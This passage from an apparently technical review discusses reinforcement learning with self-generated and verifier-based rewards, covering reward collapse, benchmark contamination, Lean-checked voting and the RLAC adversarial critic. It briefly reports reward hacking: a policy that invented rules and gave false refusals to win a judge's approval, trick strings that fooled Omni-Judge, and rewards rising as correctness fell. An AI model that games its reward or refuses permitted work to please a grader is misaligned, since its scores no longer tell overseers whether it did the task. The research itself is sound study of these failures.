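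The gain on AIME may also overstate what the model learned. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a model from the same family by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that its training data included many of the problems. Gupta and Joshi warn that this contamination threatens every result for the model on either benchmark.

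Results get worse in longer runs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training on large datasets collapsed with every reward that came from the policy itself, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In a run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the accuracy of the policy's attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

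The likely reason is that these rewards strengthen the answer the policy already favours. Accuracy improves where that answer is right, but where it is wrong, the correct answer becomes rarer and may disappear. An average score can hide this loss. Across three models in one experiment, the models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although average single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

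Updating the reward source along with the policy doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In one study, a fixed self-certainty scorer failed at about step 100, while one that changed with the policy lasted all 150 steps. Longer runs with updated scorers in other studies still collapsed.

### How much outside checking is enough?

A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this damage. In one method, the policy votes on an answer, but the normal reward is given only if a model can turn that answer into a formal proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. One of the three models tested averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 achieved with known answers. The translation of answers into formal statements is imperfect, and the pipeline's precision was 84.5%.

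Another method used correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the method selected the problems that most needed a label, but not when it selected them at random. Even a weak verifier can help if its influence is limited. One verifier that used tools had a precision of only 25% to 39%, but using it to adjust the weight of each vote improved on plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers made the results worse.

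These experiments partly support both sides. Training failed without an outside source of correctness, as the relocation argument predicts. But labelling one problem in five is much less work than labelling all of them, and the Lean method needed no answer key for its training problems. People built the proof checker once, and it can check proofs for any number of problems that a model can state formally.

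A related group of methods keeps the reference answers but drops the program that compares responses with them. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. On general questions, one method separated right from wrong responses with an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a model-based one. These methods remove the work of writing comparison rules for every form an answer can take, but the reward still undervalues correct paraphrases, and somebody must supply a reference answer for every task.

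### RLAC: a critic that chooses what to check

Wu and colleagues try to reduce outside checking without giving it up. RLAC, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, applies to tasks where an output must satisfy more criteria than anyone can check, such as a program that must handle every possible input. It trains two language models against each other, a generator that does the task and a critic that looks for mistakes. One round of training runs as follows:

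1. The generator writes several outputs for each request.
2. The critic reads each output and proposes a criterion that the output probably fails, such as a doubtful fact or an input that may break the program.
3. An external validator checks only the proposed criteria.
4. If the output fails a valid criterion, the critic earns the reward. Otherwise the generator does.
5. Both models learn from the results, so the critic gets better at finding faults as the generator gets better at avoiding them.

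An output a for a request s is fully correct only if it meets every criterion c in the full set C(s). With R = 1 for a criterion that it meets and R = 0 for one that it fails, this is the same as requiring the lowest R in the set to be 1. RLAC replaces the search for that lowest value with the critic, π_c, while the generator is π_g:

$$\max_{\pi_g}\;\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_g(\cdot \mid s),\; c \sim \pi_c(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

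Validating the one claim a critic picks is equivalent to validating every claim only if the critic always finds a false claim when there is one. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, two of them false. A critic that picks a claim at random would let the biography pass 90% of the time, while one that picks a false claim in four cases out of five would let it pass 20% of the time. A weak critic therefore causes false positives even if the validator never makes a mistake.

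Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The validator, FactScore, checked claims against Wikipedia. In each round, the generator wrote 10 biographies per person and the critic proposed 4 claims to check in each, for a total of 4,800 checks. Checking every claim would take about 36,000, since an eight-sentence biography contains roughly 30 claims.

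Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 76,800 checks with RLAC and 438,949 with a method that checks every claim. The share of correct claims was 88.9% with RLAC, 86.7% with the full checks and 72.3% with a conventional reward model. Compared with the full checks, RLAC's biographies contained on average 0.8 fewer false claims but also 0.8 fewer true ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RLAC produced more true claims and fewer false ones.

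The researchers also used FactScore to measure the final results, so the test would not reveal whether the model had learned to exploit FactScore. The count of checks leaves out the computation needed to train and run the critic. In a separate programming experiment, RLAC scored higher on average than two earlier methods while using 9% of their training data.

RLAC partly supports the claim that learning the verifier removes hand-engineering. Nobody has to list the facts in a biography or the inputs that might break a program, and nobody has to label data for the critic, because the validator supplies the labels. But the validator still depends on human work. For biographies, it relies on articles that Wikipedia's editors wrote. For code, it needs a way to determine the right output for each proposed input, and Wu and colleagues mention a reference solution that they hide from both models.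 Open-ended requests for advice have no obvious equivalent to these articles or solutions.

### Finding and repairing faults

Moving the hand-engineering also changes how people find faults. An engineer can read a test and delete an unreasonable requirement, but a judge's standard is spread over billions of parameters, so its developers have to infer faults from its verdicts. Liu and colleagues discovered the strategy of invented rules and false refusals only by reading the policy's outputs, and their subsequent changes to the prompt did not fix the gold judge.

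Written reasoning makes some faults easier to find. Mahmoud and colleagues used the judges' explanations to classify the cases where the judges wrongly gave credit. But an explanation can reveal a mistake without giving the developer a line of code to correct. A faulty rubric criterion is easier to repair because anyone can rewrite it, but when the judge misapplies a criterion, the mistake is as hard to fix as in other judgements.

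Code is less transparent than this comparison suggests. A reader can easily spot an unreasonable requirement in a test but may miss an input the test doesn't cover. Expert reviewers missed dozens of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the largest training collections are too big for people to review. At that scale, developers look for faulty tests much as they look for faulty judgements, by having a model search for them and by studying unexpected results.

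Code has its clearest advantage after someone finds a fault. A developer can correct one test without affecting other tasks, and run the new version on a known correct solution within minutes. Changing a judge affects every task it grades, so one round of retraining may remove a weakness from thousands of tasks but can also create new errors in any of them. Li and colleagues saw both effects when they hardened Omni-Judge with different sets of trick strings.

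Confirming that a repair has worked is also harder, because a judge may not give the same result twice. *The Verification Horizon* reports that one Qwen evaluator's accuracy in picking the best program varied by about 10 percentage points between repeated runs. The largest gain from a single revision of the evaluator's instructions was 6 points, so a developer would need several runs of each version to tell a real improvement from chance.
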